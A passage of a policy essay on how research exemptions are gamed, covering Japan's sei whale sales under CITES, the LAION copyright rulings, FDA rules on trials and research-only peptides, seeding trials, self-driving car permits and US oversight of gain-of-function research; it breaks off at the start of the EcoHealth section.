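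Finally, Japan argued that it sold the meat to avoid waste and to meet its duty under the whaling convention to process carcasses. CITES gives way to other treaties in some cases, but the Secretariat found that neither of the relevant clauses helped Japan. One covers marine species in Appendix II, but sei whales are in a more protected category. The other preserves treaty duties on "other aspects" of trade, but CITES itself regulated the sale of whale products. Japan therefore had to obey both treaties, and it could, because the whaling convention allows governments to issue research permits but doesn't require them to.

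The Secretariat did offer the Standing Committee a way to rule in Japan's favor, by treating fundraising for science as a scientific purpose, but warned that this would mean disregarding the treaty's emphasis on use and several principles in the guidance.

### The ruling and its effects

On 2 October 2018 the committee rejected that option. CITES's *Summary* (2018) records the committee's finding that landing sei whale meat and blubber had broken the treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *70th Meeting of the Standing Committee* (2018) lists Canada, the United States, the European Union, Niger, Israel, Mexico and Brazil among those who said Japan was not complying. The Maritime Executive's *CITES Censures Japan for Trading in Endangered Whale Products* describes the committee as nearly unanimous.

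The committee told Japan to take immediate remedial action and report by 1 February 2019, or it would consider further measures, including a recommendation to suspend certificates for sei whales. The implied threat was much larger. Maron (2019), in *Why Japan stopped some of its controversial whale hunts*, reported that other members could have stopped recognising Japan's export papers for all the tens of thousands of species under CITES. That penalty would have far exceeded the value of the whale meat, whereas the International Court of Justice had imposed none. A former head of the Secretariat told Maron that the treaty's members had used sanctions more than a hundred times and that countries usually complied within a year.

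Japan agreed at the meeting to keep its North Pacific research whaling ships in port and to issue no more sei whale certificates until the committee met again. According to CITES's *Introduction from the sea of sei whales (Balaenoptera borealis) by Japan* (2019), Japan went further on 31 January 2019 and said it would stop killing sei whales for research in the North Pacific and take only small skin samples from living animals. If scientists needed more than that, Japan would no longer decide alone whether to issue a certificate, but would explain its reasons to the committee and wait for its approval.

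Japan's departure from the whaling convention is another possible cause, because it would have ended the research permits in mid-2019 even without the ruling. But Japan had agreed to hold back its ships before it announced that departure, and CITES still prevents it from landing sei whales commercially from the high seas. CITES does not cover whales from a country's own waters, and Japan set a coastal quota of 25 sei whales in 2019, 81% below the 134 in the 2017 research permit.

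The committee had less success with meat that was already in Japan. *Japan under pressure over past hunting of endangered whales* (Larson, 2019) reported that Niger and the European Union wanted it confiscated, as members do with illegal ivory. Conservationists put the stock from the 2018 hunt alone at 1,500 tonnes. Japan said its law did not allow it to seize goods that had entered with a valid certificate. By July 2020 the institute had sold all the meat, according to CITES's *Introduction from the sea of sei whale (Balaenoptera borealis) by Japan* (2022). It returned the proceeds to the national treasury, which put the money from 2017 and earlier towards more whale research. An output rule that takes effect only after a ruling lets the user profit until then. A stricter rule would make researchers store the product until an outside body had approved its use.

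### Judging use and judging science

The two whaling cases show how differently an output rule and a purpose test work.

| | Antarctic minke whales | North Pacific sei whales |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was the killing reasonable for the research objectives? | Was the use of the meat primarily commercial? |
| Main evidence | Research plans, sample-size calculations, expert testimony | Certificates, landing records, budgets, visits to markets |
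| Who had to justify the activity | Disputed; the majority expected Japan to explain its choices | The importing government, before each landing |
| Time from first formal step to ruling | Almost four years | Just over two years |
| Next step by Japan | A smaller lethal programme | No more lethal research on the species |

The output rule required simpler evidence. Japan did not dispute the key fact, that it sold the meat, and nobody had to decide whether a study needed 850 whales a year or whether scientists could take skin samples instead of killing the animals.

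The burden of proof, which had divided the judges in the Antarctic case, was also clearer under CITES, because its text requires the importing government to be satisfied before it issues a certificate. A use that is only partly non-commercial fails. Rules of this kind favour enforcement but hurt some honest users, who lose income from sales even when their research is sound.

The comparison is less favorable on speed than the table suggests. The Secretariat first wrote to Japan about the sei whales in September 2016, and the committee ruled 25 months later. But Japan had been hunting sei whales for research since 2002 and had killed about 1,500 of them. Peter Sand, the first head of the CITES Secretariat, told Maron that the outcome was a success but complained that it had taken so long, since members had known of the issue for more than a decade. The delay came before anyone started the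 process, and the test was quick to apply after that.

The output rule was also harder to get around by redesigning the programme. After the 2014 judgment Japan could lower its sample, write a new plan and resume killing minke whales, but no new plan could make the sale of sei whale meat non-commercial. In principle Japan could have kept killing sei whales and thrown the meat away, because CITES does not regulate the killing. It chose not to, perhaps because the sales had been the aim or because the science could not continue without the money, and the rule worked in either case.

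The restriction worked because the whale meat was worth money and officials could trace it. Crews labelled every package so that it could be matched to an individual whale, and an official sailed with the fleet. Bans on selling investigational medicines also depend on a product that inspectors can find. An output rule does little when the experiment itself is dangerous, or when the user benefits from knowledge that leaves no physical trace.

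### LAION's free data set

Data are much harder to trace than whale meat. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes a free data set of 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a text description. PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) reported that major technology companies had used one of LAION's image collections to train AI image generators.

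In the second half of 2021 LAION took web addresses and descriptions from an American data set and downloaded the images. It used software to compare each image with its description and discarded the pairs that did not match well enough. It published the remaining addresses and descriptions, but not the images. Downloading the images still meant copying them, so LAION needed either permission from the copyright owners or an exception in the law.

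EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of works to extract information such as patterns and trends. The general exception, in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, covers anyone with lawful access to a work, including companies. Owners can opt out, but for works online the opt-out must be machine-readable. The research exception, in Article 3, covers research organisations such as universities and non-profit institutes. Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright Judicial Landscape in Germany* (2026) calls it the wider of the two because owners cannot opt out. Research status therefore matters most for copying works whose owners have validly opted out of the general exception.

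The German version of the research exception also guards against companies that act through a research organisation. An organisation loses the exception if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. This restricts outputs only in a limited way, because companies may still use the results, but a company that controls the organisation may not get them on better terms than others.

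### The Hamburg rulings

In April 2023 the photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his pictures in a LAION data set and asked LAION to remove them. LAION answered that it held only links. He sued LAION for copying one photograph, which it had downloaded as a preview from a picture agency's website. The site's terms banned bots and other automated programs.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024, holding that the research exception covered the download. *Landmark Court Decision in the EU* explains that the court regarded LAION's purpose as non-commercial because it gave the data set away. The court also held that Kneschke had not presented enough facts to show that companies had decisive influence over LAION. It did not decide whether the general exception applied, but suggested that an opt-out in ordinary language might count as machine-readable because AI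 systems can now understand one.

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and held that both exceptions applied. Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court's own statement, says that building the data set was already applied research, since the work was methodical, verifiable and aimed at gaining knowledge later. Commercial use by others did not change this, because no company had decisive influence over LAION. The judges found that the general exception applied because the agency's opt-out was not in the required machine-readable form. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), they held that Kneschke had not shown that software could read such a notice as an opt-out in 2021.

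Kneschke then appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. At the hearing on 3 September 2026, the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy and said the case concerned only the making of the data set, whether or not anyone later trained a model on it (Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*). Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, expected the judges to refer the dispute to the EU's top court. The Federal Court's decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

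### Abuse or lawful use

On the facts the Hamburg courts found, LAION used the exception lawfully. Under the European Court of Justice's test in the starch case, abuse requires both defeating a rule's purpose and artificially creating the conditions for using the rule, and LAION did neither. It did the work it described, published the result for everyone, and reserved no advantage for a sponsor. University researchers could use the data on the same terms as companies.

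The commercial benefit was also smaller than it may seem. LAION saved companies the work of finding and checking billions of images, but its data set contains only links. A company that wants to train a model on the pictures must download them itself, and it needs its own legal basis for doing so because it cannot rely on LAION's research status.

Many companies may have their own legal basis for training on protected works. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's top court, said in an opinion on a publisher's case against Google that the general exception usually covers such training, provided the developer avoids obviously illegal sources (Cornelißen 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). The opinion does not bind the court. If the court agrees, companies will have little reason to use a research body as cover, except for works whose owners have opted out.

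The rulings still leave room for abuse by others. If careful preparation of data counts as applied research, a company could fund a non-profit to build the data set it wants, stay out of its management, and download the result on the same day as everyone else. The company would lose only exclusivity. Outsiders would also struggle to prove decisive influence, because the evidence would be in the non-profit's contracts and correspondence. Requiring a research body to disclose its funders and any agreements about its results would shift that burden to the body that holds the evidence.

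A rule modelled on CITES would go further and cover the final use, so training a commercial model on the data set would violate the rule even if the non-profit gave the data away. But anyone can copy a data set without it passing through a port, and enforcement would require access to companies' training records. A ban on commercial use would also restrict the free sharing of results that helps to justify research exemptions. For open data, equal access combined with disclosure of funding is probably the better rule, although it would not stop a company that is willing to share with its rivals.

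## Keeping tests apart from sale and use: medicines, diagnostics and self-driving cars

Japan sold its whale meat after scientists had taken their samples, but in a drug trial researchers give people the product itself, so a trial can look much like an early sale. US law sets conditions to keep trials separate from sales, and companies have found several ways to get around them.

### Conditions for testing an unapproved product

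The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, must approve a new drug before a company may sell it there. To test the drug on people before approval, the company or other sponsor files an investigational new drug application. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA puts the trial on hold.

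The application must contain a protocol that states the study's objectives, design, doses, measurements and estimated number of patients. An ethics committee must approve the study and continue to review it. Each condition makes a particular kind of gaming harder.

| Condition | Gaming it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Protocol that FDA can review | Pure pretext, because the sponsor has to design a credible study |
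| Ethics review | Studies that put patients at risk for little knowledge |
| Amendment before a significant increase in participants | Drift from a trial into general supply |
| No promotion, commercial distribution or test marketing | Building a market under cover of a real study |
| FDA permission to charge, with a limit on the price | Selling the drug and calling the buyers participants |
| No undue prolonging | Continuing to enrol patients after the answer is known |

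The rules set no fixed cap on the number of participants, but they describe typical sizes of 20 to 80 people in the first phase, up to several hundred in the second, and several hundred to several thousand in the third. In practice, the limit is the number in the sponsor's protocol. To raise it significantly in the later phases, the sponsor must submit an amendment to the FDA and get the ethics committee's approval.

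A sponsor may charge for a drug in a trial only with FDA's written permission, and must show that the drug's cost is so extraordinary that the trial could not go ahead without payment. It may then recover only direct costs, such as manufacturing and shipping, and an independent accountant must approve the calculation. eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980) also lets device sponsors recover research and development costs. If a product costs $1,000 a unit to make and ship and $4,000 a unit to research, a drug sponsor with permission could charge $1,000, while a device sponsor could charge $5,000. Neither sponsor makes a profit on the trial, which lowers B, the gain from relabelling. A device sponsor that plans to sell the product must also explain in its application why the sale is not commercialisation.

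FDA can end a drug trial if the sponsor promotes the drug or distributes it for commercial purposes that the study does not require. It can also end a phase 2 or phase 3 trial if the plan is not reasonable "as a bona fide scientific plan", a purpose test close to the one in the Antarctic whaling case. In phase 1, FDA's review concentrates on safety. This division seems sensible, since a sponsor has little to gain commercially from a sham trial with 80 people.

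These conditions bind sponsors who file an application. The peptide sellers, drug marketers and car companies described below mostly avoided filing one, or ran studies whose real aim the conditions did not cover.

### Goods "for research use only"

Testing a chemical in glassware or on animals does not put patients at risk, so the drug rules exempt it from the application. The supplier must label the product as not for human use. It must also use due diligence to make sure the buyer regularly does such tests and will use this shipment for them. It must keep records of each recipient, quantity and batch for two years, and FDA may inspect them.

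Diagnostic kits have their own exemption. A sponsor can test a new kit without applying to the FDA if the procedure is non-invasive, any sampling poses no significant risk, and doctors confirm each diagnosis with an established method. Requiring confirmation is a good way to separate testing from use, because the new kit can be wrong without harming anyone if no patient's treatment depends on it alone.

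Kits at an earlier stage of development carry the label "for research use only", but some clinical laboratories have used them on patients. In 2011 FDA told manufacturers in draft guidance to stop supplying laboratories they knew were doing this. Manufacturers and laboratories objected, and FDA dropped the demand from the final version in 2013. It said instead that it would consider all the circumstances of a sale, including advertising and any help the manufacturer gave with clinical use.

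#### Inferring intended use from conduct

Sellers in a large grey market now put the same label on peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject to lose weight, build muscle or slow ageing. Some are copies of approved drugs such as semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic. Others are still in trials, including Eli Lilly's weight-loss drug retatrutide. Online shops sell them as powder in vials marked "not for human consumption".

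US law classifies a product as a drug according to its intended use. FDA's regulations define this as the seller's objective intent, which officials can infer from statements and the circumstances of the sale, with the label as one piece of evidence among many. CITES also looked past the stated purpose, to how the whale meat was used. FDA does not have to follow each vial to a buyer, though, because it can rely on what the seller does.

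FDA's March 2026 warning letter *Gram Peptides* (2026) quoted web pages that described appetite suppression and weight loss, and noted that the shop sold bacteriostatic water, a sterile liquid for dissolving powders before injection, alongside the peptides. FDA concluded that the seller meant customers to combine the two and that the water was therefore also an unapproved drug. Five months later, FDA's *Royal Peptides LLC* (2026) similarly cited water, a "peptide guide" and a "peptide calculator", which together gave customers the means to prepare an injection.

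This approach works well against pure pretext, because a shop that wants ordinary customers has to tell them what the product does and how to take it. The evidence is less convincing when FDA quotes dry scientific descriptions. An honest laboratory supplier could have written one of the Royal Peptides statements it cited, that semaglutide "may be examined in research involving metabolic signaling". The water and the calculator are much better evidence, since a laboratory working with cells has no use for instructions on injecting people.

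Sellers can also leave the incriminating statements to affiliates. In *The "Miracle Drug" and the Peptide Craze Breaking the FDA*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Whoriskey (2026) found that retatrutide companies kept research labels on their own sites while using social media influencers as sales affiliates. The influencers showed followers how to inject the drug and linked to the shops. FDA can treat these posts as evidence too, but it first has to find them and show that the influencers are connected to the sellers.

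The duty to check buyers would be harder to evade. A shop that sends vials to anyone with a credit card has not used due diligence, however carefully it words its website. FDA did not rely on that duty in either the Gram or the Royal letter. If it did so more often, sellers would have to produce records showing that their buyers were real laboratories, and an inspector could phone a few of them to check.

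#### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

FDA's warnings have had little effect on sales. Whoriskey counted 14 warning letters since December 2024 to companies that sold retatrutide and advertised its health benefits. In May 2026, 11 of the 14 companies still advertised retatrutide or other unapproved peptides, and eight still sold retatrutide. FDA sent one of the letters, *Lovega LLC dba Pink Pony Peptides* (2026), on 31 March. A month later, a woman associated with the company assured customers on TikTok that it was still in business.

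More than 100 companies appeared to be selling retatrutide openly, so at most about one in seven had received a letter. A letter imposes no fine, and FDA has to work with the Department of Justice to seize goods, get an injunction or prosecute. A former FDA lawyer told Whoriskey that a credible deterrent would require many more lawyers and the power to act without that department.

The FDA wrote to five more sellers in August 2026, according to Legal 500's *Federal Regulators And State Boards Crack Down On RUO Peptides* (2026). The letters covered weight-loss drugs as well as tesamorelin and ipamorelin, which sellers market for their effects on growth hormone.

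Criminal penalties are far heavier but rare. On 30 July 2026 a federal court sentenced Matthew Kawa, the owner of Paradigm Peptides, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Matthew Kawa*. According to the prosecutors' account, reprinted in Federighi (2026), *Illinois Man and Indiana Woman Sentenced Respectively to 70 Months*, Kawa received 70 months in prison and a $5 million money judgment, and his sister received 16 months. From 2019 to 2024 they sold to more than 54,000 customers in over 80 countries, and Kawa kept selling after FDA letters in 2020 and 2022.

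The money judgment only matched the $5 million that Kawa took in, so most of the deterrent came from the prison sentence. But Kawa had also told customers that FDA had registered the business and that its own American laboratories made the products. The products came from Asia, and nobody had tested them. Many vials sold as one muscle-building drug contained testosterone. A seller who supplied a pure product under a research label might face a lighter sentence. In a case closer to relabelling alone, a Massachusetts couple who had falsely marked imported drugs "For Research Purposes Only" were each sentenced to a year and a day, according to the Department of Justice.

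Politics has made FDA's signal to sellers less clear. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who oversees the agency, has called for an end to its "war" on peptides. In July 2026 an FDA advisory committee recommended letting pharmacies use six of them in medicines made to order. The vote does not bind FDA or legalise research-only sales, as Legal 500 noted. It could still encourage sellers to wait for looser rules. If officials believe that some of these products should be available, supplying them through supervised pharmacies is better than leaving people to buy them under a research-only label that buyer and seller both know is false.

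### Trials run to promote a drug

In a seeding trial, a company recruits doctors to a study mainly to get them used to prescribing its product. The patients are real and the company collects data, so the study passes a simple check for research. The company also doesn't need to charge for the drug during the study, because it profits later when the doctors prescribe it to other patients.

#### ADVANTAGE

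Merck ran the ADVANTAGE trial in 1999, around the launch of its painkiller Vioxx. About 600 doctors enrolled 5,557 patients with osteoarthritis and gave them either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller, for 12 weeks. Merck assigned the drugs at random, and neither doctors nor patients knew who took which. The stated aim was to compare side effects in the stomach and gut. A reviewer who saw only the design would have had little reason to doubt that this was research.

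Patients later sued Merck over heart problems, and the lawsuits forced it to hand over internal documents. Kevin Hill and three colleagues analysed the documents in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2008. They found that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial and handled the scientific data, and that the company had hidden the marketing aim from patients, doctors and ethics committees. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* quotes marketing staff, who wrote that the purpose was "to provide product trial among a key physician group to accelerate uptake".

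The 2003 article on the trial was also unreliable. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that it left out some participants' deaths. The article's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the study, and had written the first draft before coming to him. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 because of its risk to the heart. An honest analysis of the deaths in ADVANTAGE might have helped doctors see that risk earlier, so the trial could have produced useful knowledge even though its main aim was marketing.

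#### STEPS

Parke-Davis, then part of the drug company Warner-Lambert, ran the STEPS trial of its epilepsy drug Neurontin in the mid-1990s. It recruited 772 doctors, who enrolled 2,759 patients. The stated aim was to study the drug's safety and effectiveness as doctors raised each patient's dose until it worked. The trial had no control group, and everyone knew which drug the patients were taking, so it could provide little evidence of whether Neurontin caused any improvement.

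Samuel Krumholz, David Egilman and Joseph Ross described the trial in 2011, using company documents from lawsuits over the marketing of Neurontin. In its marketing plans, Parke-Davis treated the trial itself, rather than its results, as a promotional tool. At least two outside sources had questioned the trial's validity before it began. The company then checked whether doctors who took part prescribed more Neurontin and at higher doses, and found that they did. It left this analysis out of both articles it published on the trial.

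The prescribing analysis is particularly strong evidence of the study's purpose, because a company studying side effects has no scientific reason to measure how much its investigators prescribe to other patients.

#### Registration and ethics review today

FDA's ban on promoting investigational drugs would not easily stop another seeding trial like ADVANTAGE. The ban forbids claims that a drug is safe or effective for the use under study, but a seeding trial can work without making one. FDA might not see the trial, because trials of a drug already on the market need no application if they do not significantly increase risk and are not meant to support a new use or a significant change in advertising. FDA will not accept applications for such trials, though they still need ethics approval and must obey the ban on promotion.

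Trial registration would help more. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors to register most controlled drug trials beyond the first phase in a public database and to post the results. Later rules added a table of all deaths, which would make it much harder to leave some out, as the ADVANTAGE article did. The law might not have covered STEPS, which had no control group, but since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials not registered before enrolling patients.

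The register does not record whether the marketing department designed a study, but it does give outsiders some clues. ADVANTAGE enrolled about nine patients per doctor and STEPS fewer than four, although a company can usually run a trial more cheaply with fewer doctors and more patients each. *Clinical drug trials in general practice* used similar clues to question a Norwegian trial of esomeprazole, a stomach drug in a crowded market. The trial had recruited around 400 general practitioners with a handful of patients each, and its sample was larger than the usual statistical standard required. These clues are not proof, because a study of a rare disease may also need many doctors with few patients each. As the Norwegian analysis observed, exposing marketing trials has usually depended on internal documents from lawsuits.

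Ethics committees would probably still miss a well-designed seeding trial. They must weigh the risks to patients against the benefits and the importance of the knowledge gained, but they rely on the documents the sponsor gives them. They could ask which department designed the study, whose budget pays for it, how the company chose its doctors, and whether it will track their prescribing. A sponsor could lie, but a written lie would give prosecutors evidence, whereas Merck could simply leave its marketing plan out of the file.

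### Testing cars on public roads

People in a drug trial have agreed to take part, but testing a self-driving car also endangers pedestrians and other drivers who have no chance to refuse, so a permit has to partly substitute for their consent.

California has issued test permits for self-driving cars since 2014. Its Department of Motor Vehicles requires a company to carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, train its test drivers, and report any collision within ten days. The company has also had to file a yearly report on disengagements, which are times when the software failed or the test driver had to take over. A company needs another permit to test without anyone in the car, and a third to deploy cars for general use. The testing rules forbid charging passengers, so a company cannot run a paid taxi service under a test permit.

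#### Uber's cars in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in prototype self-driving Volvos. It had no test permit, although a permit cost only $150 and 20 other companies had one. State law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous because they still needed a person to monitor them.

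Uber's argument had some basis in the wording, but accepting it would have made the testing permit almost pointless. Any car tested with a safety driver has a person monitoring it, so a company would have needed a permit only after its software was good enough to drive alone, when much of the dangerous testing would be over. State officials replied that the permit covered cars with self-driving equipment even while a person supervised them.

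On the first day, one of the cars ran a red light. Uber blamed the human driver, but the *New York Times* later reported, citing internal documents, that the software had been driving. After a week the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber stopped. This worked much faster than FDA's letters because the cars could not lawfully use the road without registration, and officials did not have to prove what Uber intended.

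Uber then moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them and the rules were looser. It obtained a California permit in March 2017 but kept testing in Arizona. In March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal crash investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They listed Uber's poor safety practices and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. California's rules might not have prevented the crash, since they also relied on an attentive safety driver. But the case shows that a strict rule in one state achieves little if the company can move the same test to a neighbouring state.

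#### Tesla's customers as testers

In October 2020 Tesla began letting selected customers use a driver-assistance package called Full Self-Driving on city streets. It labelled the software "beta", meaning an unfinished version that users help to test, much as AI companies call some releases "experimental". By early 2023 Tesla had offered it to hundreds of thousands of drivers in North America, and new buyers in the United States paid $15,000 for it.

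Tesla told California officials that the software only assisted a driver, who had to supervise it at all times. Since 2018 the state's rules have applied to cars built for a higher level of automation, so Tesla's customers needed no test permit and Tesla did not have to report their disengagements. Uber had made the same argument, but it fit the law better in Tesla's case because Tesla sold a feature that legally left the driver in charge, while Uber was building a taxi to run without one.

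The outcome is hard to defend on safety grounds. Uber needed a permit to test with trained employees at the wheel, but Tesla could collect data from ordinary customers without one. The state based its rule on what the car was designed to do, but the danger also depends on who supervises it and how well. On the available facts, this was a lawful use of a gap in the rule.

Other rules partly filled the gap. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars after federal regulators found that the software could break traffic rules at intersections. Tesla fixed the cars with a software update and kept selling the package. In 2024 it replaced the beta label with "Supervised". As officials did with the peptide sellers, California's motor vehicle department pursued Tesla over what it told customers in its advertising. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot"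 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers. Tesla avoided having its sales licence suspended by changing its marketing.

#### California's rules in 2026

California still issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. Deployment permits have let companies such as Waymo, Google's sister company, sell rides in driverless cars. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket.

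The yearly disengagement reports have been a weak source of evidence. Companies test on different roads and decide which interventions to count, so a low number can mean that a company tested on easy roads or left some interventions out. In 2025 the department proposed permits for heavy trucks and wider reporting of system failures, stalled cars and hard braking. Stalls and hard braking are easier to compare across companies because the car's data records them.

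Reporting requirements deter abuse only if a company loses more by hiding a problem than by disclosing it. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because, it said, Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fine, since it stopped driverless operations across the country.

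### Risk, payment and the decision to sell

In all three fields, an inspector can learn a lot by asking who bears the risk, who pays, and whether the results can change the decision to sell.

| Activity | Who bears the risk | Who pays | Can results change the decision to sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of an unapproved drug | Volunteers who have consented | Mostly the sponsor | Yes, approval depends on them |
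| Research-only peptides | Buyers | Buyers | No, sellers run no study |
| ADVANTAGE and STEPS | Patients unaware of the marketing aim | The company | Perhaps, but the plans did not depend on them |
| Car testing under a California permit | Test drivers, passengers and other road users | The company | Yes, the company needs another permit to deploy |
| Tesla's beta software | Customers and other road users | Customers | Only in part, as Tesla was already selling it |

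Payment is the easiest of the three to check, and a bank record is often enough. Checking it exposes the peptide sellers immediately but doesn't catch seeding trials. An inspector who looked only at money would have passed both ADVANTAGE and STEPS.

Risk is more useful for deciding how strict an exemption's conditions should be than for deciding whether the work is research. Volunteers can accept a danger they understand, but Merck's patients agreed to take part without knowing why the company had recruited them. Bystanders cannot consent to a self-driving car test on a public road, which justifies requiring insurance and a permit even for a genuine experiment.

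Whether a study's results could affect the decision to sell is the criterion closest to the purpose of testing, but it needs careful wording. Companies run legitimate safety studies on products already on sale, which may lead to a new warning or a withdrawal, and basic research may involve no product at all. For a study of a product, a regulator could require the sponsor to state in advance which results would make it stop, change or delay the sale. The device rules already do part of this by requiring a sponsor to end a study of a high-risk device promptly if the data show that approval cannot be justified. A company could set a threshold that no plausible result would cross, so a reviewer would need to check the threshold as well as the commitment to act on it.

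## Deciding who classifies the work: pathogen research in the United States

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its plan to the FDA. For years, American rules on the most dangerous pathogen research had no such requirement. Expert reviewers saw a project only if the agency that wanted to fund it had classified it as dangerous.

Nobody doubted that the work was research. But the rules exempted some kinds of research, such as surveillance of natural viruses, from the extra review. Relabelling in this field would mean passing off a risky experiment as one of the exempt kinds.

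### Research that could also do harm

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. A study of how flu viruses spread may help health officials prepare for a pandemic or help someone start one. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but allows peaceful research, so governments must manage this risk mostly through their own rules.

In gain-of-function research, scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of this work is harmless. The argument in the United States has centred on the small part that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

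The oldest controls rely on lists. Laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program and admit inspectors, whoever funds the work. Separate dual-use policies applied to institutions with federal life-science funding and covered certain experiments with 15 listed agents. The researcher identified the risky work, the institution assessed it, and the funding agency approved a plan to reduce the risk.

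A list is easy to apply, since a laboratory either has the Ebola virus or does not, but it misses new hazards. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of the virus that causes COVID-19. In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about planned work that could enhance the virus, which was not on the list. In response, CDC added certain hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the 2003 SARS virus that November. The list still did not cover a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains that Boston University researchers reported in October 2022.

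CDC did not list the COVID-19 virus itself because the paperwork and inspections would have slowed testing and treatment. The law let CDC exempt people responding to an emergency, but for no more than 60 days, which was too short for a pandemic. CDC therefore left the virus off the list for everyone, including those doing high-risk research.

### The 2014 pause and its exceptions

In 2012 two teams funded by the US health department published studies describing how they had made a bird flu virus able to spread between mammals. In 2014 federal laboratories disclosed unrelated safety lapses. CDC staff had mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and FDA researchers had found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room.

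In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function research that scientists could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 21 projects that contained such experiments.

The pause did not cover tests on naturally occurring viruses unless those tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project as urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. By the time the pause ended in December 2017, NIH had allowed ten of the 21 projects to proceed.

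That is not evidence of abuse, because several of the ten concerned MERS, which was killing about a third of known patients, so the claim of urgency was plausible. But the exemption was self-judging throughout, since NIH had chosen to fund these projects, decided which of them the pause covered, and then decided which deserved an exception.

### The 2017 framework and its exclusions

The health department replaced the pause with a review process called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). The White House had issued guidance for all federal departments, but only the health department set up a review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

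P3CO covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. It becomes an enhanced one if scientists make it more transmissible or more virulent. The review worked as follows:

1. The funding agency decided whether it could reasonably anticipate that a proposal would create, transfer or use such a pathogen.
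2. If so, it referred the proposal to a review group in the health department.
3. The group weighed the risks against the benefits, looked for safer methods, and assessed whether the laboratory could do the work safely.
4. The group made a recommendation, which the funding agency could reject.

P3CO excluded pathogens found in nature, however dangerous. It also excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing viruses, and activities associated with developing and producing vaccines. There were good reasons for the last two exclusions, since health officials cannot wait for a committee before they sequence samples from an outbreak, and vaccine makers routinely need virus strains that multiply quickly. But both exclusions are based on the purpose of the work, and the danger comes from what scientists do to the virus, whether or not it is for a vaccine.

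GAO mainly criticized the first step, because the department had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people could read the phrase as more likely than not, and others as certain. NIH officials considered the criteria clear enough, but the NIH institute for infectious diseases, which funds most of this work, had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

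The department also kept the reviewers' names and qualifications secret. Officials said staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research, which is a good reason to withhold names. GAO replied that the department could still publish the reviewers' expertise and explain how they applied the criteria.

#### Four projects in seven years

ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page by the health department's preparedness office, lists all four projects that reached the P3CO group. In 2018, NIH referred two bird flu projects that had been under the pause, and the group approved them with changes. NIH referred a third project in 2019 and a fourth in 2024, and the group found the risky parts of both unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the third project and none of the fourth.

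GAO had described the 2019 case differently in its 2023 report. It wrote that the group found the work acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. The risky part did not go ahead in either account, but outsiders can't tell which one is right about the group's view because the group's assessments are not public.

For comparison, NIH officials told the auditors for GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects each year involving the 15 agents in the dual-use policies. Most of them would not have enhanced a pandemic pathogen, so the right number of referrals was much lower than 200 and may even have been four. But a low count could also mean that NIH had missed many cases, and nobody outside the funding agencies routinely checked the proposals that those agencies had decided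 not to refer.

### The EcoHealth grant

The best-documented example of such a decision involves a grant that NIH made in 2014 to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York. EcoHealth studied the risk that coronaviruses in bats would spread to people, and passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

#### Why NIH did not count the work as covered

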